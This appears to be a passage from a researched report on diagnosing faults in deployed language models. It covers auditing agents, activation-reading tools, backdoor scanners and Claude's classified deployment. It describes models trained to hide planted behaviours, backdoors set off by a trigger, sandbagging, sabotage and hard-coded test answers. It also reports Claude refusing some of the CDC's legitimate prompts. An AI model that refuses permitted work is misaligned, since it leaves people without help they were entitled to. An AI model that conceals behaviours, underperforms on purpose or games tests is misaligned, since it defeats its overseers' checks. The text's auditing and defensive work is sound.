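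- With **text completion**, the investigator leaves out the chat template, so the model is no longer answering as an assistant. Given only the word "Dear", it writes a letter, and the letter may touch on subjects that were common in its training.
- With **user-turn sampling**, the investigator ends the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes what a user might ask, which can reveal the kind of user it met in training.

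Sheshadri and colleagues also built a "scaffolded" version of each of these tools. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, sends them to the target and returns the results to the agent. The agent can give the helper a hint about what to look for, but doesn't have to write every prompt itself.

A seventh tool, Petri, is an automated auditor that holds long conversations, based on a list of scenarios, with a model. The agent received summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri's judge scored as most worrying or bizarre.

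The last five tools are white-box. Two steer the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations, either to make it more honest or to imitate the effect of a prefill. The other three (sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles) turn activations into labels, words or sentences that an investigator can read.

### Which tools helped

The table gives the success rates from the revised version of AuditBench, averaged over all 56 models.

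| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | A chat service that accepts system prompts | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user-turn sampling, without a helper | Control of the exact text the model reads | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Control of the exact text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | Control of the exact text | 53.2% |
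| Scaffolded prefilling | Control of the exact text | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Ability to change activations | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded tools clearly beat ordinary chat. Their ranking relative to each other is less certain, because there are only 14 behaviours and a tool that happens to suit two or three of them gains several points. The same sampling techniques gave no improvement on average when the agent had to write its own prompts.

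The averages also obscure a large difference between the two kinds of planted behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and in 82.6 per cent on those trained with KTO. Because the four groups are equal in size, we can calculate from the overall average that it succeeded in only about 31 per cent of runs on models trained on conversations. The difference probably arises because a document-trained model, when left to write freely, produces text like the documents that describe its secret.

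White-box tools helped only with the easiest group. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, their average success rate differed from that of ordinary chat by less than a percentage point. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four points.

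The gains could be large on particular behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. An agent with ordinary chat identified this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features about AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses activations.

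No white-box tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user-turn sampling, in which the model writes the user's part, exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such people.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AuditBench* was surprised that training a model to resist questioning had weakened the white-box tools about as much as the black-box ones. Another replied that the result is mostly evidence against today's white-box tools, and much less against the whole approach. The reply seems fairer, because the experiments tested only five tools, and the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle needed several stages of filtering before an agent could use their output.

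### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check still didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, although it was a good tool. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

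Some tools hindered the agents. Agents given Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those given the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Petri lowered the overall success rate to 30.9 per cent, though it helped with models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. Honesty steering did more harm because steered models produced false confessions, which the agents then investigated.

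The third explanation is that agents saw the evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Such clues are much easier to interpret when the answer is already known.

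A host's staff could have the same difficulties. A hospital's IT department would probably learn less from a sparse autoencoder and a list of several thousand features than from a program that sends a hundred well-chosen prompts and displays the replies. AuditBench used the same small model as the investigator and as the helper that wrote the prompts, so the improvement came from organising the work better.

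### Who controls the exact text

Sheshadri and colleagues class prefilling, text completion and user-turn sampling as black-box tools because the investigator sees only text. That label can mislead a host or a customer, because the three tools go beyond ordinary chat, which the researchers compare to what most model services offer. If a service applies its own chat template and accepts only finished messages, the investigator can't remove the template or have the model write the user's turn. The service also has a reason to restrict prefilling, which can draw out answers that a model would otherwise avoid.

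Anyone who runs the weights in their own serving software can use all three techniques without training in interpretability. For example, the engineer who repaired Kimi K2 on vLLM bypassed the faulty template by sending text to an endpoint that accepts raw input. A host can use such an endpoint for text completion, and for the other two techniques by ending the text in the right place.

The main practical difference is therefore whether an investigator controls the exact text the model receives. In AuditBench, this control improved results by up to 22 percentage points when the investigator also had a helper to generate prompts. Being able to read activations as well added much less. A host that can reach closed weights only through a chat interface may be no better placed to diagnose the model than an ordinary customer.

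The techniques need many attempts and may still fail. In the original 2025 game, user-turn sampling revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples. Another technique, in which the model completes a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour, did so in 11.4 per cent. An investigator would need about 250 samples with the first technique, or 25 with the second, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one such sample. But in the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found that both techniques almost never worked after concealment training, so a host that finds nothing with them has learned little about whether the model is sound.

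### What training data adds

The AI agents in the 2025 game depended heavily on the training data. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the data were key to winning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, and some won without the data.

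The data was still far more useful. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent without the data, four to five times that of the baselines. With it, Dubach notes, a plain keyword search finds the fault in seconds.

This comparison overstates how useful training data is, because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective using documents that described it plainly, and nobody writes such documents about an accidental fault. If political training did make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, searching the data for "insecure code for Tibet" would probably find nothing.

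Two accidental faults are better evidence. The first was in AuditBench itself. While checking their agents' conversations, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the conversations they sampled. Of the 2,240 affected conversations, 2,235 came from models trained with KTO, so the KTO stage was the likely cause. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in its data had a user's message where the assistant's answer belonged. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In a targeted test of the worst model, the fault rate fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent.

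Anyone who had downloaded one of these models could have detected and reproduced the fault. They might have traced it to KTO by comparing several of the models. But they would have needed the training examples to explain the fault and to know that correcting them would be enough to fix it.

The second fault appeared in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. A host with the weights and the same tool could have found the lead in the activations, but would have needed the developer to trace it to the training data.

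Training data can also expose deliberate tampering. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that an AI monitor could pick out planted training examples. But auditors running black-box tests on the finished models found nothing unless they knew whom the models favoured.

A developer can also use its data to train a clean copy for comparison. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examines 108 models poisoned with bad examples in the fine-tuning data for one task. The investigator had to pick the affected task from 141 candidates. When the only reference was the model before fine-tuning, two methods that compared internal states did worse than a simpler one that compared next-token probabilities. When the reference was a clean copy fine-tuned on the same task, two white-box methods placed the right task among their top three for all 108 models.

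A better reference therefore helped the investigator more than access to the model's internals, much as the choice of reference deployment mattered for Kimi K2. The paper calls the simpler method black-box, though it needs next-token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. It also calls access to clean copies a strong assumption. Outsiders would rarely have them, but a developer that kept its data could make one.

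### Investigators who can retrain a copy

A host with the weights can also change them and observe how the model responds. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on open examples of a behaviour they suspect it has, adjusting only a small share of the available parameters. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns it more readily than one that doesn't. If the training can change too many parameters, both models learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

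The first test used five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Ten attacks, five of them based on prefilling, drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both models in a pair. Training 5 per cent of the parameters told apart the two models in all five pairs. The method also distinguished smaller versions of seven AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen3-14B.

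The most relevant result for hosts concerns a fault that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When only 5 per cent of its parameters were trained, its level of false claims reached 64 per cent of that produced by unrestricted training. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model.

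The investigator has to suspect the behaviour but doesn't have to know what triggers it. With DeepSeek-R1, the investigator would have to suspect insecure code but wouldn't have to think of Tibet as the trigger. The method would not reveal the trigger, however, and it requires a comparison with another model or with other behaviours. Kane and colleagues chose the seven AuditBench models partly because those models showed their behaviours clearly, and they did not test the method against other tools in a realistic audit. They suggest that companies that already sell fine-tuning as a service could offer it to outside auditors, who would then not need the weights.

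In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own learned behaviours. They made about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained one add-on to make every copy report what it had learned. The add-on also works on other models fine-tuned from the same Llama model, so a host could use it without repeating the training, but only on models from that family.

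With this add-on, the standard AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller than it looks, because scaffolded text completion alone reached 58.0 per cent after Sheshadri and colleagues corrected their faulty KTO data. The 59 and 58.0 per cent figures probably come from different versions of the models, so they don't show which tool is better.

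Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to the replica of the 2025 model. With the add-on, the replica reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the objective that caused them.

### Planted faults and real ones

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, and the agent starts with that information. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a sound model. The results are also harder to apply to a real incident because a run counts as a success even if only one of the agent's ten guesses is right. A host would have to test all ten, without a known answer to check them against.

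Games that include sound models better show how often investigators raise false alarms. In January 2026, Anthropic asked a human auditor working with an AI agent to judge five models. Three of them committed sabotage, such as deleting data, when working inside Anthropic, but generally not elsewhere. The auditor identified all three and accused neither of the sound models. However, the test was easy because the three models had not been trained to conceal this behavior.

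*Auditing games for sandbagging* describes a contest over five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Using black-box techniques and probes that look for signs of deception in the activations, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. After they were allowed to fine-tune the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. The UK's AI Security Institute found that training a model on good answers was effective at removing sandbagging but less effective at detecting it, and noted that outside testers do not always have the access needed for such training.

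Planted behaviours also differ from natural ones, and it isn't clear which are easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces in a model's activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are. But planting a behaviour can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Tests on damaged models could therefore underrate the tool. This may affect AuditBench less, since three of its retrained models kept about 95 per cent of the original's ability to follow instructions.

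AuditBench is also modest in scale, with its main results coming from a single 70-billion-parameter model and a small investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help from scaffolding. A stronger investigator might write its own prompts or make sense of a feature list that Haiku 4.5 ignored, which could change the ranking of the tools. Shenoy and colleagues kept the same standard agent, so their higher score is not evidence either way on whether a stronger one would change the ranking.

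Hosts have one advantage over the AuditBench agent, which began with nothing and had to find the behaviour before it could describe it. A host usually begins with a complaint, which gives it at least one example of the behaviour and some idea of the setting. An operator whose bookings have the wrong flat numbers already knows what is going wrong, and the hard part is finding the cause.

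## Tools for reading a model's internals on the host's own machines

A host that runs the weights itself can look inside the model for the cause of a misbehavior. It has to record the model's activations during a request that goes wrong, but serving software normally discards them to save time and memory. The serving program vLLM offers little support for reading or changing activations, so researchers at IBM wrote a free plug-in, vLLM-Hook, that does both.

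### How vLLM-Hook works

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three steps. Before deployment, researchers study the model in ordinary research software and decide which of its internal numbers matter for the behaviour they want to watch. They then list those numbers in a configuration file. The vLLM Hook plug-in reads the file and records or changes the numbers while the model serves requests.

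The example file for Granite 3.1 8B, one of IBM's open-weight models, lists 41 attention heads in layers 6 to 19. An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one.

During a request, a piece of code called a worker copies the listed numbers. vLLM processes many users' requests in one batch, so the worker has to extract the part that belongs to each request. An "analyzer" then turns the copied numbers into a usable result, such as a risk score. The plug-in comes with three workers. One saves hidden states (the activations that pass from layer to layer), another saves the numbers needed to recompute attention, and the third changes hidden states to steer the model's answers.

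IBM's demonstrations mostly detect known kinds of trouble. Attention Tracker detects prompt injection, in which outside text, such as an email, is written to override the operator's instructions. It adds up how much attention the chosen heads give to the original instruction, and a low total suggests an attack. Other demonstrations use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. One estimates the chance that the model will invent an answer, before it writes its first word. Another estimates the chance that an agent's next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's output.

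IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a more ambitious use. An imaginary bank has customised a model to recommend the bank's products, but 1 per cent of the time the model names a rival's product instead. The bank gives vLLM-Hook the bad answers, and the tool identifies the connections in the model that caused them and applies a fix.

The plug-in can fetch the activations the bank requests, but the bank still needs someone who knows which ones to request and how to interpret the result. Ko and colleagues treat the first step, finding out which activations matter, as outside the project's scope.

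### Speed and storage

Recording a few numbers from inside a model adds very little time. Ko and Chen (2026) timed the injection detector on Granite 3.1 8B in *vLLM.hook*. A run took 1.060 seconds without detection and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of 1 per cent. When a second call to the model checked the prompt instead, the run took 1.153 seconds, an increase of 9 per cent. These timings come from a short demonstration, not a busy server, and they warn that recording too much can make a service significantly less usable. A rival tool, DMI-Lib, kept the slowdown below 7 per cent, according to *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026).

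The overhead depends largely on how many tokens the host records. IBM's *vLLM.hook* online documentation reports that recording only the last token takes about the same time regardless of prompt length. vLLM's built-in method of extracting hidden states must also load an extra model, which leaves less memory for the key-value cache.

Storage is a bigger problem. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers at every layer, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Alibaba’s Qwen‑Scope*. If each number takes up 2 bytes, the hidden states for one token require

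64 × 5,120 × 2 = 655,360 bytes

A 2,000-token conversation therefore produces about 1.3 gigabytes. The table compares this with other choices for a host that handles 50,000 such conversations a day.

| What the host saves | Per conversation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each | 8 kilobytes | 0.4 gigabytes |
| Hidden states of the last token, all layers | 655 kilobytes | 33 gigabytes |
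| Hidden states of every token, one layer | 20 megabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Hidden states of every token, all layers | 1.3 gigabytes | 66 terabytes |

*vLLM Lens* describes another plug-in, which reduces the burden somewhat by moving activations to the server's ordinary memory and compressing them without loss. But most hosts would do better to save the tokens and recompute the activations for the few conversations that matter.

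A host worried about faults that a replay doesn't reproduce, like Claude's compiler error in 2025, could keep all hidden states for an hour and delete them if nobody complained. In this example, that would take about 2.7 terabytes of storage.

### Sparse autoencoders

Somebody still has to make sense of 5,120 numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder translates them into a short list of active features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is

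*f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *f* lists the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild the activation from the features. Training sets the tables of numbers *E* and *D* and the offsets *a* and *b*. The function σ sets weak features to zero. A typical autoencoder has far more features than the activation has numbers, but training keeps most of them inactive by minimising

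‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and λ sets the price of each active feature.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, *x* = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features that point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the offsets are zero and *E* measures how far the activation extends in each direction, the strengths are 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If σ removes strengths below 4.5, only the third feature remains. The rebuilt activation is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so this feature alone describes the activation exactly. Researchers name the feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If these are all postal addresses, they might label it "address".

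In practice, autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations with some error and miss some features altogether. McDougall and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure an autoencoder's quality.

An active feature may also be a symptom of a fault rather than its cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of two sizes that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a planted trigger. Features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. A host that finds a suspicious feature should therefore turn it off and check whether the fault disappears.

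### Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope

Training autoencoders for a whole model is expensive, so hosts benefit when the developer does it. In December 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models. It covers the base and chat-trained versions of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has autoencoders for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the layer's other main component) and the hidden state.

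The release offers a wider choice for four layers of each model, with up to a million features for the hidden state. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside an MLP and help researchers trace how one feature leads to another. Only the two smallest models have transcoders that span all the layers.

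A host can ignore most of this. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the hidden-state autoencoders at the four selected layers for finding features linked to a particular behaviour, and describes those with about 262,000 features as suitable for most people.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that making the collection involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as in the largest Gemma 3 model. Few hosts would have the resources to do the same for a model of similar size, let alone for one as large as DeepSeek-R1.

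*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a comparable release by Alibaba for its own models. The release contains 14 sets of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, according to Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba looks for features that are unusually active when a model mixes languages or repeats itself, and uses them in training to make these faults less common.

Hosts of many other models must train their own autoencoders or rely on outside researchers. A Gemma host may also need new autoencoders when it upgrades, because those trained on Gemma 3 do not fit the activations of Gemma 4, which Google has since released (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

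A host without sparse autoencoders may lose little. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that researchers can learn almost as much from components the model already has. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Google DeepMind itself has lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, and McDougall and colleagues list how well these tools perform against simple methods as an open question.

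### Readers that answer in plain language

Another group of tools describes activations in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models that answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could record the activations from a bad answer and ask the oracle what the model had inferred about the user.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model's activations in words without being given a question. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The versions for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

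Anthropic has released trained readers for four open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A host running a different model can train its own reader, as *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did for Qwen3-8B.

Running a reader is slow because it generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer of a 2,000-token conversation would take 600,000 tokens. An investigator therefore has to choose a few positions, such as the tokens just before the answer goes wrong.

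Readers also produce made-up details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the reader for Claude Opus 4.6 named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. A reader can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts.

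It can be hard to know where an answer from a tool that reads activations came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the answer tells the host nothing that isn't already in its log. If a tool can recover text from activations, stored activations are also a privacy risk, and the host should protect them as carefully as the conversations themselves.

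### Real faults and simpler methods

The strongest evidence for these tools comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, where one of them helped Anthropic trace a language-switching fault to the model's training data. In one case, its descriptions of the model's internals mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka" in an English prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word was not the cause. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the new language well before the model began to write in it.

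The same reader helped explain a second fault. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, the researchers asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The reader's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this explanation.

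Both investigations took place at Anthropic, and the work on language mixing also came from a developer, Alibaba. There is much less evidence of hosts using these methods to diagnose accidental faults. IBM says several businesses use vLLM-Hook, but the bank in its example is hypothetical.

Simpler methods often do as well or better. On AuditBench, the best tools that used only text beat those that used activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five tests they used to measure their readers' progress. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) predicts that a monitor reading the transcript can tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones in cases where a monitor based on the reader cannot. It argues that training rewards descriptions for telling activations apart, which is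 different from telling truth from falsehood.

A host should therefore start with the text, as the engineer who repaired Kimi K2 did by reading the finished prompts. Activations are more useful when the text doesn't explain the behaviour, as when Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian.

### Scanning weights for a planted trigger

A host may also want to inspect weights before using them, particularly if it fears that someone has poisoned an update with a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss it because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

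Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that searches for the phrase. It requires the model's files, but no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner uses user-turn sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, under 510 combinations of settings. A poisoned model often reproduces some of its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
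2. It collects pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It places candidate phrases from this text before ordinary questions and measures the effect. With a real trigger, the model tends to process the phrase almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and reports a backdoor if the difference is large enough.

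The last step needs a suitable measure of difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one for backdoors that always produce the same text and another for backdoors that produce insecure code. A host looking for some other behaviour might need to design its own measure.

The tests covered 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88 per cent) that had learned to repeat a fixed insult and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

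These results are promising, but all 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same insult. The results therefore show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but not that it works across different triggers. With only 13 clean models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to about 25 per cent.

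Even a low false-alarm rate would matter to a host that scans many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. Scanning 1,000 models would then produce about 20 false alarms and at most one real detection. The scanner supplies the suspected trigger phrase, so engineers can check a flagged model by entering the phrase and examining the answers.

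According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss triggers that a developer has planted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they did not study triggers that vary with the context.

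The scanner would probably miss the behaviour that CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1, even if it was deliberate. The suspected triggers are subjects, such as Tibet, that people can mention in many ways. The scanner also reports an insecure-code backdoor only if a trigger phrase more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and R1's rate rose by less than 50%.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding the general subject of a trigger. On a public model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a subject to explore.

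A host may be able to find a backdoor trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker had adapted to the method, the recovery rate fell to 0 of 16. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if a skilled attacker might have known how the scanner works.

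### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Autoencoders, probes and readers fit the weights on which somebody trained them, but many hosts change the weights by fine-tuning or compressing them.

A reader often still works after the model it was trained for is lightly fine-tuned. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused readers without retraining them, and the quality of the rebuilt activations dropped noticeably only for the largest model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested readers on 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The unchanged readers named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, often enough for an investigator who checks many positions to notice it. Training a new reader for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than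 the audit.

A host that did the fine-tuning usually has the original model, so it can also compare the two models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned copy's and had the reader describe the difference. This revealed the secret word in most of their models.

There is less evidence about compression, which changes the activations slightly. An autoencoder or probe may or may not still work after this change. The host can check by running the same text through the original and compressed models and comparing how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations of each. It should also retest any alarm on examples with known answers, because a threshold chosen for the original weights may be wrong for the compressed ones.

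If the tools no longer fit the compressed model, the host can replay the failure on the uncompressed model and study the activations there. If the failure doesn't recur over enough replays, compression is a likely cause.

### Closed weights on a cloud platform

According to IBM's article, vLLM-Hook works only with open-weight models. Technically, the host needs only to run the weights in serving software that it can modify. A cloud company that serves a closed model might meet this requirement, but its contract with the developer may forbid it to inspect the model's activations. Such contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't tell what they allow. On Amazon's newer serving engine, recording activations would also be possible only if the designers had built it in.

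Even with permission, the host would need tools made for that model. Anthropic has trained readers for several Claude models but has released readers only for open-weight models. Each reader begins as a copy of the model it describes, so sharing a Claude reader with a cloud company would mean handing over another set of valuable weights. It would be safer for Anthropic to replay the failing conversation on its own copy of the model and read the activations there, if the customer agreed to share the conversation.

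## Claude inside classified American networks

A customer on a classified network may not be free to share a conversation in which the model failed, and the developer cannot see it unless the customer grants access. The best public description of such an arrangement is Judge Rita Lin's order of 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the Northern District of California. It describes how the Department ran Claude and how little of this Anthropic could see.

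Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and strikes targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and within days Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Lin found for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public.

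The government had defended the designation partly by describing what Anthropic might do to a model inside military systems, so both sides had to tell the court what a developer can do there.

### What Anthropic can see and change

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or to a main contractor, and afterwards only responds to feedback and requests. It can't read the Department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told the appeals court the same thing in April, adding that it had no "kill switch".

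Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He is not a neutral witness, but the government had strong reason to contradict him and did not. On 17 March, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during a military operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk of updates. In a later filing, the government told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

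The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The monitor would also be little help in finding most faults, because it scores prompts rather than answers. A harmless request that got a badly wrong answer would presumably receive a low score.

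Ramasamy also stated that a deployed model cannot "degrade or change" on its own. That is true of the weights, but the answers may still change because they also depend on the serving software, as with Kimi K2 on vLLM. On a classified network, the Department and its contractors control that software. Users who complained that Claude had got worse could be right even if nobody had touched the model. Fixed weights do help an investigator replay a failure months later on exactly the same model.

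To change a Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces the old one, rather than patch it like ordinary software. Before the Department approves a new version, its staff and the cloud providers run security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines from other models and with people's answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations.

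The lack of a remote shutdown protects the Department from interference, but it could also delay the response to a dangerous fault. If Anthropic learned from other customers that one version had such a fault, it could withdraw that version from its own service at once, but on the classified network it could only warn the Department and wait for it to act.

### The refused prompts at the CDC

The government's main example of a restriction that got in the way involved the commercial version of Claude, not one on a classified network. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The order does not describe the prompts. Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in the company's other case.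 A disease agency's questions about dangerous microbes might look like requests for such help, but this is only a guess at why Claude refused.

A refusal is about the easiest fault to detect because the user sees it immediately. The CDC's staff also knew that their work was legitimate, which the model had no reliable way to check. They would have had more trouble finding the cause, since the refusals could have come from Claude's training or from a separate safeguard.

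Once Anthropic knew about the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The CDC could explain what it needed, but Anthropic controlled the restrictions. The partners' role is less clear, but they probably ran the platform the CDC used to reach the model. In an email from December 2025 or later, Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved". The fault took some time to repair even though it was visible and nobody was hiding it.

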